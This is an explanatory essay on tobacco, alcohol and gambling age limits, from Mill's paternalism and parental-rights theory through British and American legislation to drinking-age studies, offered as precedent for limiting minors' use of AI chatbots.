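# Age limits on tobacco, alcohol and gambling as precedents for restricting minors' use of AI: state protection and parental choice

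## Who decides for a child, and the kinds of age limit

An age limit is a legal rule that bars people under a set age from buying, receiving or using something. Governments apply age limits to tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and since 2025 lawmakers have proposed or passed similar limits on AI chatbots. Supporters and opponents of the new limits both cite the older ones as precedents. They disagree about whether an age limit reduces use and harm, and about whether the state or the parent should decide what a minor may do. A minor is a person below the age of legal adulthood, which is 18 in most countries.

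### Paternalism and the exception for children

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, only in the belief that this will leave the person better off. A law that stops a sixteen-year-old from buying cigarettes fits this definition well enough, with two complications. First, such a law usually binds the shopkeeper in order to protect the customer. The encyclopedia calls this "impure" paternalism, since the law restricts more people than it protects, and gives a ban on making cigarettes as its example. Second, a legislature may not be acting only for the teenager's good. It may set a drinking age partly to protect teenagers and partly to protect other people on the road when those teenagers drive home. The second reason is not paternalist, so objections to paternalism do not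 apply to it.

The classic objection comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) holds that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good may be a reason to argue or plead with him, but never to force him. Mill limits this doctrine to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and says the young "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury".

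Mill's exception for children follows from his reasons for valuing liberty. Later in *On Liberty* he argues that a voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is desirable to the chooser, or at least endurable. That evidence is much weaker when the chooser cannot yet understand what the choice involves. Mill also expects persuasion to replace force, and persuasion requires a listener who can weigh reasons. Anyone who wants to interfere with an adult's choice must therefore justify doing so, but when the chooser is a child, the burden of proof shifts to whoever objects to the interference.

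Mill named no age for the exception and left the law to set one. He also extended the exception to whole societies that he considered "backward", and defended despotism over them, which few readers would now accept. Yet he refused to extend it to the English working class. He wrote that limiting the number of beer houses to make drink harder to get treats labourers as children.

Mill made a separate argument about sellers, which applies even when their customers are adults. He opposed prohibiting alcohol because it also has legitimate uses, but he called dealers' financial interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justifies restrictions on them. He was less sure about gambling. He thought people should be free to gamble in private, but he found considerable force in the case for closing public gambling houses and declined to decide whether they should be closed. The argument about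 sellers does not depend on whether customers are competent to choose, so a lawmaker who thinks seventeen-year-olds may be capable of choosing could still rely on it.

Few people deny that adults may sometimes override a child's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes the main dissenters, the "liberationists" of the 1970s and 1980s, who wanted children to have all the rights of adults. One of them, Cohen, suggested that a child who lacks some capacity could borrow it from an adviser. *Children's Rights* objects that if the child must follow the advice, the adviser is a paternalist, and if the child may ignore it, borrowing the capacity achieves nothing.

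A harder objection to answer is that any exact age limit is arbitrary. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months hardly differs from someone aged 18 years and 1 month, yet only the older one may buy a beer. Defenders answer that age stands in for capacities that do grow with age, and that any threshold will produce odd results near it. Testing each person instead would take a huge amount of administrative work. People disagree about what the test should contain, it might unfairly disadvantage some groups, and the officials running it could abuse it. These difficulties are a stronger reason to rely on age when the right in question is less important. An occasional injustice to a mature seventeen-year-old seems tolerable for the right to buy cigarettes, but some philosophers think the state should accept the burden of testing for more basic rights. The encyclopedia also concludes that different rights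 may come at different ages, because some choices demand more understanding than others, and that these ages should be consistent with one another.

Older teenagers remain the hard case. The philosopher Franklin-Hall has argued that adolescents may already be autonomous and still be at a stage of life that merits some paternalism. The rules also partly affect how mature young people become. Ryan (2024), in *Children's Autonomy Rights Online*, points out that responsibility can lead a young person who is ready for it to behave like an adult, while too much too early may have the opposite effect.

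### The parent's claim

Most of the disagreement is about overriding a child's parent rather than the child. Ryan, a law professor writing about social media, separates four situations. The parent and child may agree but disagree with the state. The parent and the state may agree against the child, who then has almost no chance of prevailing. The state may side with the child against the parent. Or all three may want different things.

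A single age limit can have several of these effects at once, because households differ. Suppose a sixteen-year-old wants to drink and his mother forbids it. A law against selling him alcohol helps her, because the shop will refuse him when she is not there. If the parents next door would let their daughter buy an occasional beer, the same law overrules them. Age limits therefore have no single effect on parents' authority. Much depends on how many parents are in each position and on what exactly the law forbids.

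Parental autonomy is parents' authority to decide how their child is raised, including which risks the child may take. American courts protect it as a constitutional right. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people should be free in their own concerns, but that a father's control over his children is power over other people, which the state has a duty to supervise. He wanted the state to require every child to be educated and to fine fathers whose children failed to learn to read.

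Defenders of parental choice most often appeal to parents' knowledge of their children. In *The Enduring Importance of Parental Rights*, Huntington and Scott (2022) argue that the law defers to parents because they are well placed to know what an individual child needs, and because letting outsiders contest their decisions would expose the child to family disruption and litigation. They add that deference matters especially for marginalised families, since other people's judgments may reflect bias. A single age limit for everyone does ignore what a mother knows about her own fifteen-year-old. But if the rule binds only shopkeepers, it doesn't bring in social workers or family courts, so there is little risk of disrupting the family. That risk returns if the law punishes parents or children.

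Parents also have interests of their own. *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the argument that people find intimacy and meaning in guiding a child, and lose much of this if the state controls so much that they merely carry out its will. How much authority that justifies is unclear. In *Family Values*, Brighouse and Swift base their whole theory of the family on the goods of the parent–child relationship, but conclude that those goods do not require parents to have rights as extensive as they have now. Montague, as reported in the same encyclopedia article, doubts that parents have such rights at all, because a right normally serves its holder, who may choose whether to use it, whereas parents hold their powers for the child's sake and may not decline to look after the child. Austin has replied that parents still choose how to meet their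 obligations, which may be enough for a right of some kind. A family's intimacy does not obviously depend on whether shops will sell cigarettes to its children. A ban on sharing wine at the family table comes closer to the kind of intrusion that would damage that intimacy.

The last main ground is diversity of upbringing. Although Mill was suspicious of fathers, he thought the state should require education without directing it, and he called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". Guggenheim (2018), in *The (Not So) New Law of the Child*, notes that even scholars who want to limit parental rights accept that parents' control fosters pluralism and protects children from standardisation by the state. The argument is strongest for schooling, religion and access to ideas. It is weaker for alcohol, which has a place in some religious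 rites and many family customs, and weakest for cigarettes, which few families regard as part of their way of life.

How far parental authority limits the state depends on where that authority comes from. *Parental Rights*, from the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, treats parents' authority as prior to the state's, which is only subsidiary. Zinigrad (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of education, arguing that parents' discretion is a regulatory authority, not a right, and serves society's interest in a good education for the child. On the Heritage view, an age limit that overrules parents needs special justification. If Zinigrad's account extends beyond schooling, lawmakers may change which decisions they leave to parents as their own understanding of a good upbringing changes.

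### Where the parent's authority runs out

Nearly everyone accepts that harm to the child limits parents' authority, but people disagree about how much harm is required. Ryan describes the approach of the *Restatement of Children and the Law*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, under which the state restricts parents' authority only where their decisions pose a risk of serious harm. Courts have ordered treatment for a child with a life-threatening illness against the parents' wishes, but have hesitated in milder cases. This test is hard to apply to tobacco, alcohol and gambling because one cigarette or one bet rarely does serious harm. The danger is that a habit may form, and it shows up more clearly in a population than in any one child.

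In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit based on a child's "right to an open future". He argued that some rights, such as choosing a religion or an occupation, belong only to adults, but other people can violate them while the person is still a child. In his example, cutting off the legs of an infant who cannot yet walk violates a right that the child could use only later. Adults must therefore hold these rights in trust. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) observes that the trustee protects them partly from the parents and partly from the child, so the idea applies to both disputes that age limits raise.

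It is less clear what the right requires. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three readings. On the strong reading, adults must keep open every option that the grown person might permissibly choose. This is implausible, since serious training in music, for example, closes off other careers. On the weak reading, adults must only let the child's capacities develop, which almost nobody disputes. The moderate reading asks for a reasonable range of skills and options, and most philosophers who cite Feinberg adopt it. Millum objects that Feinberg's argument gives us no way to decide which options belong in the range, so we have to decide on other moral grounds, and the right itself adds nothing. In *No right to an open future* (2025) he goes further and argues that any sound claim based on this right can rest instead on the child's interests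 or on other, uncontroversial rights.

The objection seems right when applied to age limits. An addiction that begins at fourteen may well narrow a person's choices as an adult, but a glass of wine at a wedding probably does not. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often early use leads to lasting dependence, which is a question about harm. The right can also be a reason against a restriction. In *Beyond Home and School*, Dailey and Rosenbury argue that children need access to ideas from outside the home, free from broad parental control, to be able to choose their own way of life later. This argument does not give children a claim to tobacco, but it matters when the restricted product provides information or conversation.

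Parental choice also has a practical limit, because a parent may know the child very well but know little about the product or what the child does with it out of sight. Writing about social media, Ryan argues that parents' authority is strongest at home, and that their control as a whole is seriously weakened if they cannot control what a child uses elsewhere. This supports rules that help parents carry out their decisions, such as requiring shops to refuse to sell to children. It is a weaker argument for overruling a well-informed parent who has decided to say yes.

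### Five kinds of rule

Two countries with the same drinking or smoking age may forbid quite different things. The examples below illustrate each type of age limit and do not describe any particular country's law.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves to the parent | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale ban | Businesses | The parent may provide the product or refuse it | A shop must turn away a 15-year-old who asks for beer, but her father may give her one at home |
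| Supply ban | Everyone, parents included | The parent may refuse the product but may not provide it | The father who pours that beer breaks the law |
| Possession ban | The young person | The parent may refuse, but a parent's permission does not prevent the penalty | A police officer fines a 16-year-old for carrying cigarettes |
| Consent rule | The business, which needs a parent's agreement or presence | The parent decides | A studio may pierce a 14-year-old's ears once a parent has signed a form |
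| Design duty | The maker | The parent decides whether the child uses the product, and sometimes controls its settings | A games company must switch off purchases on children's accounts |

A sale ban mostly removes the child's power to buy without a parent's help. This helps parents who object to the product, and parents who don't object can still provide it themselves, with some inconvenience. The complaint that the state has taken over the parent's job is therefore much stronger against a supply ban. A possession ban punishes the child it is meant to protect, so it is "pure" paternalism, in the encyclopedia's term, and Mill's argument about greedy sellers does not support it.

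Consent rules depend on somebody checking that the signature is really a parent's, and they do little for a child whose parent signs without reading. A design duty makes the product less dangerous for those who use it, instead of simply allowing or banning it. Lawmakers then have to decide what counts as a safer version, and some products have none. Legislatures often combine types of rule, such as a sale ban and a fine for the young buyer, so a study of "the age limit" may be measuring the combined effect of two rules.

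### Two ways of measuring an effect

If fewer teenagers smoke after a country raises its tobacco age, the cause may be the new age limit, a tax rise, or a decline that began years earlier. Ideally, researchers would assign age limits to places at random, but legislatures do not pass laws that way. Researchers use two methods to try to make up for this.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change in places that did not. Imagine two neighbouring provinces. In the first, 20% of 16- and 17-year-olds smoke; the province then raises its tobacco age from 16 to 18, and two years later 14% smoke. In the second, which keeps its old law, the share falls from 18% to 15% over the same period. The estimated effect is

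(14 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −6 − (−3) = −3 percentage points.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the whole six-point fall look like an effect of the law. Comparing the two provinces only at the end would have shown a one-point gap.

The method assumes that without the law, smoking rates in the two provinces would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the rates moved in parallel in earlier years. The assumption fails if the first province also raised its tobacco tax, or if it passed the law because attitudes there were already turning against smoking. Substitution, the replacement of a restricted product or source with another, can also distort the results. If teenagers crossed the provincial border to buy cigarettes, sales would fall in the first province and rise in the second, and a study that counted packs sold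 would exaggerate the law's effect. A survey asking teenagers whether they smoke would be more reliable, if they answer honestly.

Regression discontinuity compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. It troubles philosophers that two people a few weeks apart in age live under different rules, but the method works because such people are alike in almost everything except what they may legally buy. Suppose the drinking age is 18, and researchers count alcohol-related hospital visits per 100,000 people at each month of age. They find 39 visits at 17 years and 10 months, 40 at 17 years and 11 months, 52 at 18 years and 1 month, and 53 at 18 years and 2 months. Visits rise by one per month on both sides of the limit, so extending each trend to the eighteenth birthday gives 41 visits from below and 51 from above. The difference of 10 visits is the estimated effect of legal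 access.

That estimate is reliable only if nothing else changes at 18. In many places young people gain other freedoms on the same day, and some get drunk to celebrate, so researchers often look separately at the days around the birthday. A small jump is also hard to interpret. Alcohol may do little harm at that age, or the limit may barely restrict seventeen-year-olds because most already get alcohol from friends and parents. The result applies to people close to the cut-off, so it doesn't show how the same law affects fourteen-year-olds or whether people who start later drink less at thirty.

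## The first age limits and the courts on parental rights, 1880s to 1968

Legislators passed the first age limits decades before anyone could test them with methods like these. They relied on reports from police officers, clergymen and charity visitors, and worried mostly about public order and children's morals and physical growth. People knew that drink and tobacco were hard to give up, but they had no science of addiction to explain why.

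### Cigarettes in the American states

In 1881 James Bonsack patented a machine that made cigarettes far faster than workers could roll them by hand. Cigarettes became cheap, and shops sold them singly, so children could afford them. Apollonio and Glantz (2016), in *Minimum Ages of Legal Access for Tobacco in the United States*, trace the laws that followed. New Jersey banned tobacco sales to under-16s in 1883. New York did the same in 1886 but let a child buy with a written order from a parent or guardian. The state's legislators expected the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, tobacco and gambling, to help enforce the law. Twenty-six states and territories had banned cigarette sales to minors or cigarette use by minors by 1890, with age limits from 14 to 24.

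Californian dealers accepted written orders and doctors' prescriptions from minors until 1911, when the state raised its age limit for tobacco from 16 to 18 and abolished both exceptions. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that many of the orders were probably bogus, and few shopkeepers seem to have cared. In 1900 it had written that nearly every tobacconist in the city broke the law a dozen times a day.

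By 1920, nearly every state had some age limit on tobacco sales. Fourteen states, closer to a third than a half, explicitly set it at 21. Another eight barred sales to "minors" without defining the word. It is reasonable to add those eight, since 21 was the usual age of majority, but their laws are less certain evidence. Apollonio and Glantz say that half the states had set the age at 21 or higher. Their chart also treats states that temporarily banned cigarettes for everyone as having an age limit of at least 21.

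States later lowered their age limits, though unevenly. Iowa raised its limit from 16 to 21 in 1934 and lowered it to 18 in 1964. The Maine Legislature's *An Act Relating to the Sale of Cigarettes* (1939) cut the state's limit from 21 to 16. The Act covered anyone who gave a cigarette to a child under 16 or obtained one for him, so on its face it applied to parents as well as shops. Ten states lowered their limits from 21 between 1954 and 1963, nearly all to 18.

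Apollonio and Glantz blame tobacco industry lobbying for the earlier cuts in age limits. They show that the companies had a motive and resisted higher ages. In 1969 American Tobacco's lobbyists accepted bans on sales to under-18s but opposed any return to 21, and Philip Morris warned in a 1986 plan that an age of 21 "could gut our key young adult market". The evidence that lobbying caused the earlier cuts is weaker. Industry reports from 1959 and 1963 mention the changes without comment, and newspapers reported that lawmakers wanted lower ages because they could enforce them more strictly. Smoking had also become respectable. After the army put tobacco in soldiers' daily rations in 1918, it must have been hard to argue that a twenty-year-old veteran was too young to buy it. Congress did not raise the national age from 18 to 21 until December 2019 (Marynak, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020, *State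 and Territorial Laws Prohibiting Sales of Tobacco Products*).

### Betting circulars and the beer jug

Britain's Parliament dealt with betting before cigarettes. The *Betting and Loans (Infants) Act 1892* (Irish Statute Book) punished people who, for profit, sent "infants", which then legally meant anyone under 21, circulars inviting them to bet or borrow. The penalty was up to three months in prison or a fine of £100. The Act did not stop infants from betting. If a circular went to an infant at a school or university, the court would presume that the sender knew the recipient's age unless he could show good reason to think otherwise. The Act also voided any promise a person made after turning 21 to repay a loan taken out before then.

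This law took nothing away from parents, and it helped them against strangers who approached their children without their knowledge. In Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the Earl of Aberdeen describes circulars that reached his twelve-year-old son at school. They assured the boy that if he borrowed money, his father need not know. Viscount Midleton told the Lords that nobody could accuse them of legislating in a "grandmotherly spirit". Lord Norton gave a moral warning that amounted to a theory of addiction. He compared a schoolboy's small bets to the first steps in dram-drinking, which he said were certain to end in "slavery to an unconquerable passion".

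Some members of the Commons had objected to the bill on the grounds that it was a rich man's bill and that it punished the tempter but not the young person who gave in. According to Hansard, Lord Herschell, its sponsor, answered both objections in the Lords in 1892. He said that families of small means had written to him in support, and that it made no sense to punish infants when the law protects them because their judgement is immature. Lenders may have adapted quickly, since Hansard records that in May, weeks after the Act passed, an MP asked about newspaper advertisements for loans addressed directly to minors.

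The 1901 bill on children and alcohol provoked much more anger because it interfered with an errand that parents gave their children. The law already barred English publicans from serving children under 13 for drinking on the premises. But a child of any age could still collect beer to take home, and many working families sent one to fetch a jug for dinner. In Hansard (1901), the bill's mover, Crombie, argued that the public house corrupted these children and that they learned to drink by sipping on the way home. He added that drink would handicap Britain in its commercial struggle with other nations.

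His opponent Major Jameson said that the bill made the publican usurp the parent's place, and quoted a Royal Commission's warning about "parental discretion and the convenience of working men". He predicted that mothers would instead pool their money to buy gallon jars of beer, and that children would fetch drink from members' clubs. To show that age limits were useless, he pointed out that Scotland, where the age was 14, spent far more on drink per head than Ireland, where it was 13. But the two countries also differed in many other ways.

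The Commons gave the bill its second reading by a majority of 318 (Hansard, 1901), but the promoters then cut the age from 16 to 14 to placate opponents. By August the argument had turned to class. Sir James Fergusson, MP for a working-class part of Manchester, called the bill an invasion of working people's liberties (Hansard, 1901). He said richer households kept beer at home, while poorer ones had only the wife or children to send for it. Richard Bell, a trade union leader, replied that for every working man who drank beer with his dinner a hundred did not, and that many of those who did would gladly give it up to keep children out of pubs. Both men based their claims about what workers wanted only on their own experience.

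The bill by now punished whoever sent the child as well as the publican. James Hope objected that it was "not the business of the State to attempt to instruct parents", and proposed an exception for a parent's signed order, much like the one New York had adopted for tobacco. The House rejected it. Onward (1902), a temperance magazine, reported the final terms, which from New Year's Day banned sales to under-14s except in corked and sealed vessels holding at least a "reputed pint". A father could therefore still pour his son a beer at home or send him out for a sealed bottle, but could no longer send him to fetch beer in a jug.

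### The Children Act 1908

Herbert Samuel, a Liberal minister, introduced a much larger children's bill in February 1908, which covered juvenile smoking among other subjects (The Spectator, 1908). The government based its case mainly on physique, citing a 1906 House of Lords committee and the Committee on Physical Deterioration, which an earlier government had set up amid alarm about unfit army recruits (Hansard, 1908). One MP complained in the *Children Bill* debate that supporters were giving boys' smoking "a kind of flavour of immorality", and thought the health argument was easier to defend (Hansard, 1908).

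As introduced, the bill would have forbidden under-16s to smoke in the street, which is a possession ban. The Act created no such offence, but required police constables and park keepers in uniform to seize cigarettes from anyone apparently under 16 found smoking in public. It let them search boys but not girls. Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, doubted that this kind of policing would work. The Spectator (1908) reports his argument that boys would take the law as a dare, become keener to smoke and make a sport of outwitting policemen. Lupton, a Liberal, ridiculed the smoking clauses as an invasion of parental control.

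The age limits restricted parents in some situations but not others. The Act fined shopkeepers who sold cigarettes to anyone apparently under 16, "whether for his own use or not", so a father could not send his son to buy a packet for him. He could send the boy for pipe tobacco if the shopkeeper had no reason to think the boy would smoke it himself. He could also give his son a cigarette at home without breaking the Act's smoking provisions.

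Parents had no such freedom to give alcohol to very young children. Nobody could give it to a child under five except on a doctor's order, in sickness or for some other urgent cause. This was a true supply ban, though few people would defend a parent's choice to give alcohol to a child that young. *Beer for the Children* (*Sheffield Evening Telegraph*, 1909) reports what the chairman of the Doncaster court called the first case of its kind. A policeman saw James Beckett give beer to his two small children on the road outside a shop. Beckett said they were thirsty, and the court fined him 2s. 6d. plus costs. The policeman would not have seen him do it at home, which is the usual difficulty with enforcing a supply ban. Parliament carried the rule over into a 1933 Act, where it survives under the heading *Giving intoxicating liquor to children under five*.

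The 1908 Act also banned children under 14 from the bars of public houses, with a few exceptions such as the publican's own children. Many children waited near the door instead. *A Grave Question* (Moss, 2009) describes this problem and the drink trade's campaign between the wars to revoke the ban in the name of family recreation.

It is hard to say whether the tobacco limit had much effect. The Home Office counted 83 prosecutions for selling to under-16s in England and Wales in 1911, and none over vending machines, according to Hansard (1913). The number may be small because shopkeepers obeyed the law or because the police ignored it.

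### American courts divide the authority

British parents who disliked these laws could only complain to Parliament, but Americans could ask a court to strike a law down. Between 1923 and 1968, the US Supreme Court worked out how far a state could overrule a parent. None of its four main cases on this question concerned tobacco, alcohol or gambling.

Two Supreme Court decisions in the 1920s limited states' power over children's education. In 1919 Nebraska forbade schools to teach foreign languages to children who had not passed the eighth grade, and it convicted Robert Meyer, a teacher at a Lutheran school, for teaching a ten-year-old to read German. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923) the Court reversed the conviction. It held that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment includes the right to "establish a home and bring up children", and that parents could therefore engage Meyer to teach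 theirs. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, the Court wrote that a child is not "the mere creature of the State" and blocked an Oregon law that would have required nearly all children between 8 and 16 to attend public schools.

The Court considered harm in both decisions. It saw nothing harmful in knowing German, and it described the private schools in *Pierce* as useful and not inherently harmful. It also accepted that a state may require children to attend some school and may inspect those schools. Both cases therefore gave little support to a parent who wanted to give a child alcohol.

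*Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) came closer to an age limit. Massachusetts barred girls under 18 and boys under 12 from selling magazines in the street, and it punished adults who supplied the magazines or let a child in their care sell them. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, took her nine-year-old niece and ward out to offer religious magazines in the street. Prince argued that the law violated her religious freedom and her rights as a guardian, and that the girl was safe because Prince was standing nearby.

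The Court upheld her conviction. It repeated that the care of a child belongs first to the parents, but said that the state has wider power over children's conduct than over adults', and gave compulsory vaccination and child labour laws as examples. It reasoned that an adult's presence might reduce the dangers of street work but could not remove them all. Parents may be free to become martyrs, the Court wrote, but not "to make martyrs of their children". Justice Murphy, the only member who voted to reverse, argued that the state had not shown that this activity posed any serious danger to the child. The majority let the legislature judge the risk for children as a class, as it must be able to do to set an age limit. The majority also said that its ruling went no further than the facts of the case.

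A sale ban reached the Court in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). Sam Ginsberg, who ran a luncheonette on Long Island, had sold a sixteen-year-old boy two magazines with pictures of nude women. Adults could lawfully buy them, but New York banned selling anyone under 17 sexual material that it defined as harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It held that a state may apply a broader definition of obscenity to minors than to adults. Because obscenity has no constitutional protection, New York needed only a rational basis for its ban. The justices doubted that science had established the harm the legislature feared, but they did not require proof. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court refused to extend this leniency to violent video games.

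The majority gave two reasons why New York could act. The first was that parents, who are responsible for their children's well-being, are "entitled to the support of laws designed to aid discharge of that responsibility". The majority stressed that parents could still buy the magazines for their children. The second reason was the state's own interest in the welfare of the young. Justice Fortas, dissenting, denied that the law helped parents. He thought that convicting a shopkeeper without asking whether the magazines were really obscene gave the state a role in raising children that was foreign to American tradition.

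Both reasons can support a ban on cigarette sales, but a supply ban has to rely on the state's own interest and on *Prince*.

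## The drinking age lowered, raised and tested, 1970 to today

American states changed their drinking ages often and at different times in the 1970s and 1980s, which allowed researchers to compare places with and without a particular age limit. The changes mostly affected people aged 18 to 20, and nearly all the research is about that group. American law treats people of that age as adults for most purposes, and their parents have no legal authority over them. The dispute has therefore been mainly between the state and young adults, and how far the findings apply to children is uncertain.

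### Old enough to vote

When national Prohibition ended in 1933, about two-thirds of the states set a drinking age of 21, and few changed it before 1970. Grant (2011), in *Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age*, counts 29 states that lowered it over the next few years. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment gave eighteen-year-olds the vote in 1971, and the army was sending them to Vietnam. Miron and Tetelbaum (2009), in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, suggest that legislators thought anyone old enough to die for the country was old enough to drink, but add that the reasons are not well understood and may have varied by state.

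The argument for a drinking age of eighteen appeals to consistency. A legislature that lets an eighteen-year-old vote, enlist, marry and sign a lease has judged him competent to make decisions that could ruin his life. Mill's exception for the young no longer covers him, so a law that stops him buying a beer for his own good is paternalism towards an adult. The argument doesn't apply to a fourteen-year-old, who may do none of these things.

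Wagenaar and Toomey (2002), in *Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws*, reply that Americans acquire rights at many different ages. They may hunt at 12, drive at 16, vote at 18, sit in the House of Representatives at 25 and become president at 35. Each age, they argue, should depend on the dangers and benefits of the activity. The ages for public office are poor examples, since barring a young man from office takes away none of his private freedom. The general point is sound, but it explains only why the right to drink might come later than the right to vote, not why the state should protect an adult from himself. For that reason, the danger to other people on the roads became central to the case for 21.

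Two courts accepted the road safety argument. Wagenaar and Toomey describe a 1978 federal case over Michigan's return to a drinking age of 21. The court held that drinking is not a fundamental right and that the evidence on crashes gave the state a rational basis for its law. It added that the law only postponed drinking and imposed no permanent disability. In 1996 Louisiana's Supreme Court held that a drinking age of 21 did not violate the state constitution's rule on age discrimination, again because of highway safety.

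### Back to 21

Soon after the states lowered their drinking ages, researchers began to report more crashes among young drivers. Thirteen states raised the age again between 1976 and 1980, usually by one year, and twelve more had done so by the end of 1983. Grant writes that public attitudes also changed in this period. Americans had tended to regard road deaths much as they regarded earthquakes, and television comedians joked about drunk driving. In the early 1980s hundreds of new organisations, most famously Mothers Against Drunk Driving, began to campaign against it.

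States that acted alone also created a new danger. Teenagers drove to a neighbouring state to buy alcohol and then drove home, and people began to call such state lines "blood borders". One state's law could therefore cause deaths in another, which was a good argument for a national drinking age. In November 1983 a presidential commission recommended 21 for the whole country, and a Gallup poll that year found more than three-quarters of Americans in favour. President Reagan, the main objector, changed his mind in June 1984 and signed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act a month later.

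The politicians were more certain than the evidence allowed. At the signing, Reagan said that teenage driving deaths had fallen by 31% in Michigan after it raised its drinking age. A 1981 study by Alexander Wagenaar contains the same figure, but for crashes in which police reported that a driver aged 18 to 20 had been drinking, not for deaths. Because such reports can be unreliable, Wagenaar also counted single-vehicle crashes at night with a male driver, which often involve alcohol, and found that they fell by 18%. When he did the same analysis for Maine, these nighttime crashes fell by 19%, but crashes with reported drinking rose slightly. Grant read the transcripts of the congressional hearings and found that supporters of the Act quoted the 31% while its opponents quoted the increase in Maine. Choose Responsibility, a group that wants to lower the drinking age, paid for Grant's research,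 but the findings reflect badly on both sides and can be checked against the public transcripts.

Congress had to act indirectly because the amendment that ended Prohibition left the states free to regulate alcohol. The Act threatened to withhold highway construction money from any state whose drinking age was below 21 on 1 October 1986. Each state still decided whether parents could give their children alcohol at home. Several legislatures complied under protest. Seven, including South Dakota's, provided for repeal of the higher age if the courts struck down the Act, and Texas and Kansas arranged for the lower age to return if the federal penalty expired.

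South Dakota sued, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld the Act. Under the Court's test, as Miron and Tetelbaum describe it, Congress may attach a condition to federal money if the condition serves the general welfare, is unambiguous, relates to the federal interest in the programme and breaks no other constitutional rule. The Court held that reducing deaths among drivers aged 18 to 20 was reason enough to intervene, and that the money was a "relatively small financial inducement" that did not amount to compulsion. Justice O'Connor dissented and doubted that a uniform age of 21 would save as many lives as its supporters promised. Because the dispute was between a state and the federal government, the justices did not have to decide whether a twenty-year-old has any claim to buy a drink. By the end of 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21, and none has lowered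 it since.

### Adding up the studies

Wagenaar and Toomey searched for every study of the drinking age published between 1960 and 1999 and found 241 separate analyses. They rated an analysis as high quality if it followed places or people over time, had a comparison group, and used either a random sample or complete records. These are the results of the high-quality analyses:

| Outcome | Analyses | A higher age significantly reduced it | A higher age significantly increased it |
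|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption | 33 | 11 | 1 |
| Crashes and drunk driving | 79 | 46 | 0 |
| Other problems, such as injuries and crime | 23 | 8 | 0 |

The remaining analyses found no significant effect or did not report whether their result was significant. This count doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it treats two analyses of the same Michigan crashes as separate evidence. Still, if the drinking age made no difference to crashes, chance should have produced roughly as many significant increases as decreases. It is hard to explain 46 significant results in one direction and none in the other by chance, unless journals refused to publish the opposite results.

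The evidence on drinking is weaker than the evidence on crashes, even though the law is supposed to prevent crashes by reducing drinking. Poor measurement probably explains part of this. Officials record fatal crashes carefully, while many studies of drinking relied on teenagers' survey answers or on sales figures that covered buyers of all ages.

Shults and colleagues reviewed much of the same research to estimate the size of the effect. According to *Environmental and Contextual Considerations*, they found that alcohol-related crashes rose by about 10% when states lowered the drinking age, and fell by an average of about 16% among people under 21 when states raised it to 21. Later studies covered more states and longer periods, and found smaller effects. Grant lists six from 1999 onwards that estimated that deaths fell by between 3% and 11%, with an average of 6% or 7%.

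The most quoted numbers in this debate depend on which of these estimates is right. The federal road safety agency calculated that a drinking age of 21 had prevented 17,359 deaths between 1975 and 1997. Wagenaar and Toomey explain that the agency assumed the law cuts deaths by 13%. If the true figure is 6% or 7%, the total falls by about half. Because the total is calculated from the results of the crash studies, it adds no evidence to them.

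Surveys of high-school seniors show a decline in drinking that is consistent with an effect of the law but could easily have other causes. *Preventing Impaired Driving* reports that the share who had drunk alcohol in the past year fell from 88% in 1980 to 75% in 1997. The share who had taken five or more drinks on one occasion in the past two weeks fell from 41% to 31%. The surveys had no comparison group, and attitudes to alcohol were changing across the country.

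All this happened with very little enforcement. In the purchase tests that Wagenaar and Toomey collected, between 44% and 97% of shops and bars sold alcohol to young buyers without asking for identification, and the police rarely acted against sellers. Where they did, sales to under-age buyers fell sharply. In Denver, under-age buyers succeeded in 59% of attempts before a police campaign and 28% afterwards.

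The law could reduce crashes even though so many shops ignored it. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* suggests that the age of 21 established a norm and that many people obey laws because they think it right to do so. Another possible explanation is that a teenager who has to try two shops, or ask an older friend, will sometimes not bother.

### What happens on the twenty-first birthday

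The economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin avoided comparing states at all and used regression discontinuity at the age of 21.

Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, first checked whether people drink more once they turn 21, and found that the number of days on which they drink rises by 21% at that age. They then looked for a similar jump in deaths. Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011) explains that death rates from car crashes fall gradually with age both before and after 21, because drivers become more careful as they mature, but jump at 21 itself. Death rates from all causes rise by 9% at 21.

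Deaths in motor vehicle accidents rose by 14%, suicides by 15%, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30%, while deaths from internal causes, such as disease, hardly changed. That is what one would expect if alcohol was responsible, since a few weeks of legal drinking cannot cause liver disease. Dividing the 9% rise in deaths by the 21% rise in drinking days gives about 0.4, so each 1% increase in drinking days goes with a 0.4% increase in deaths. This estimate is valid only if turning 21 affects the death rate solely through drinking.

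*The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011) combined this method with evidence from changes in state drinking ages in the 1970s and 1980s. Conversable Economist reports the paper's estimate that a drinking age of 18 would cause about eight more deaths a year for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 20.

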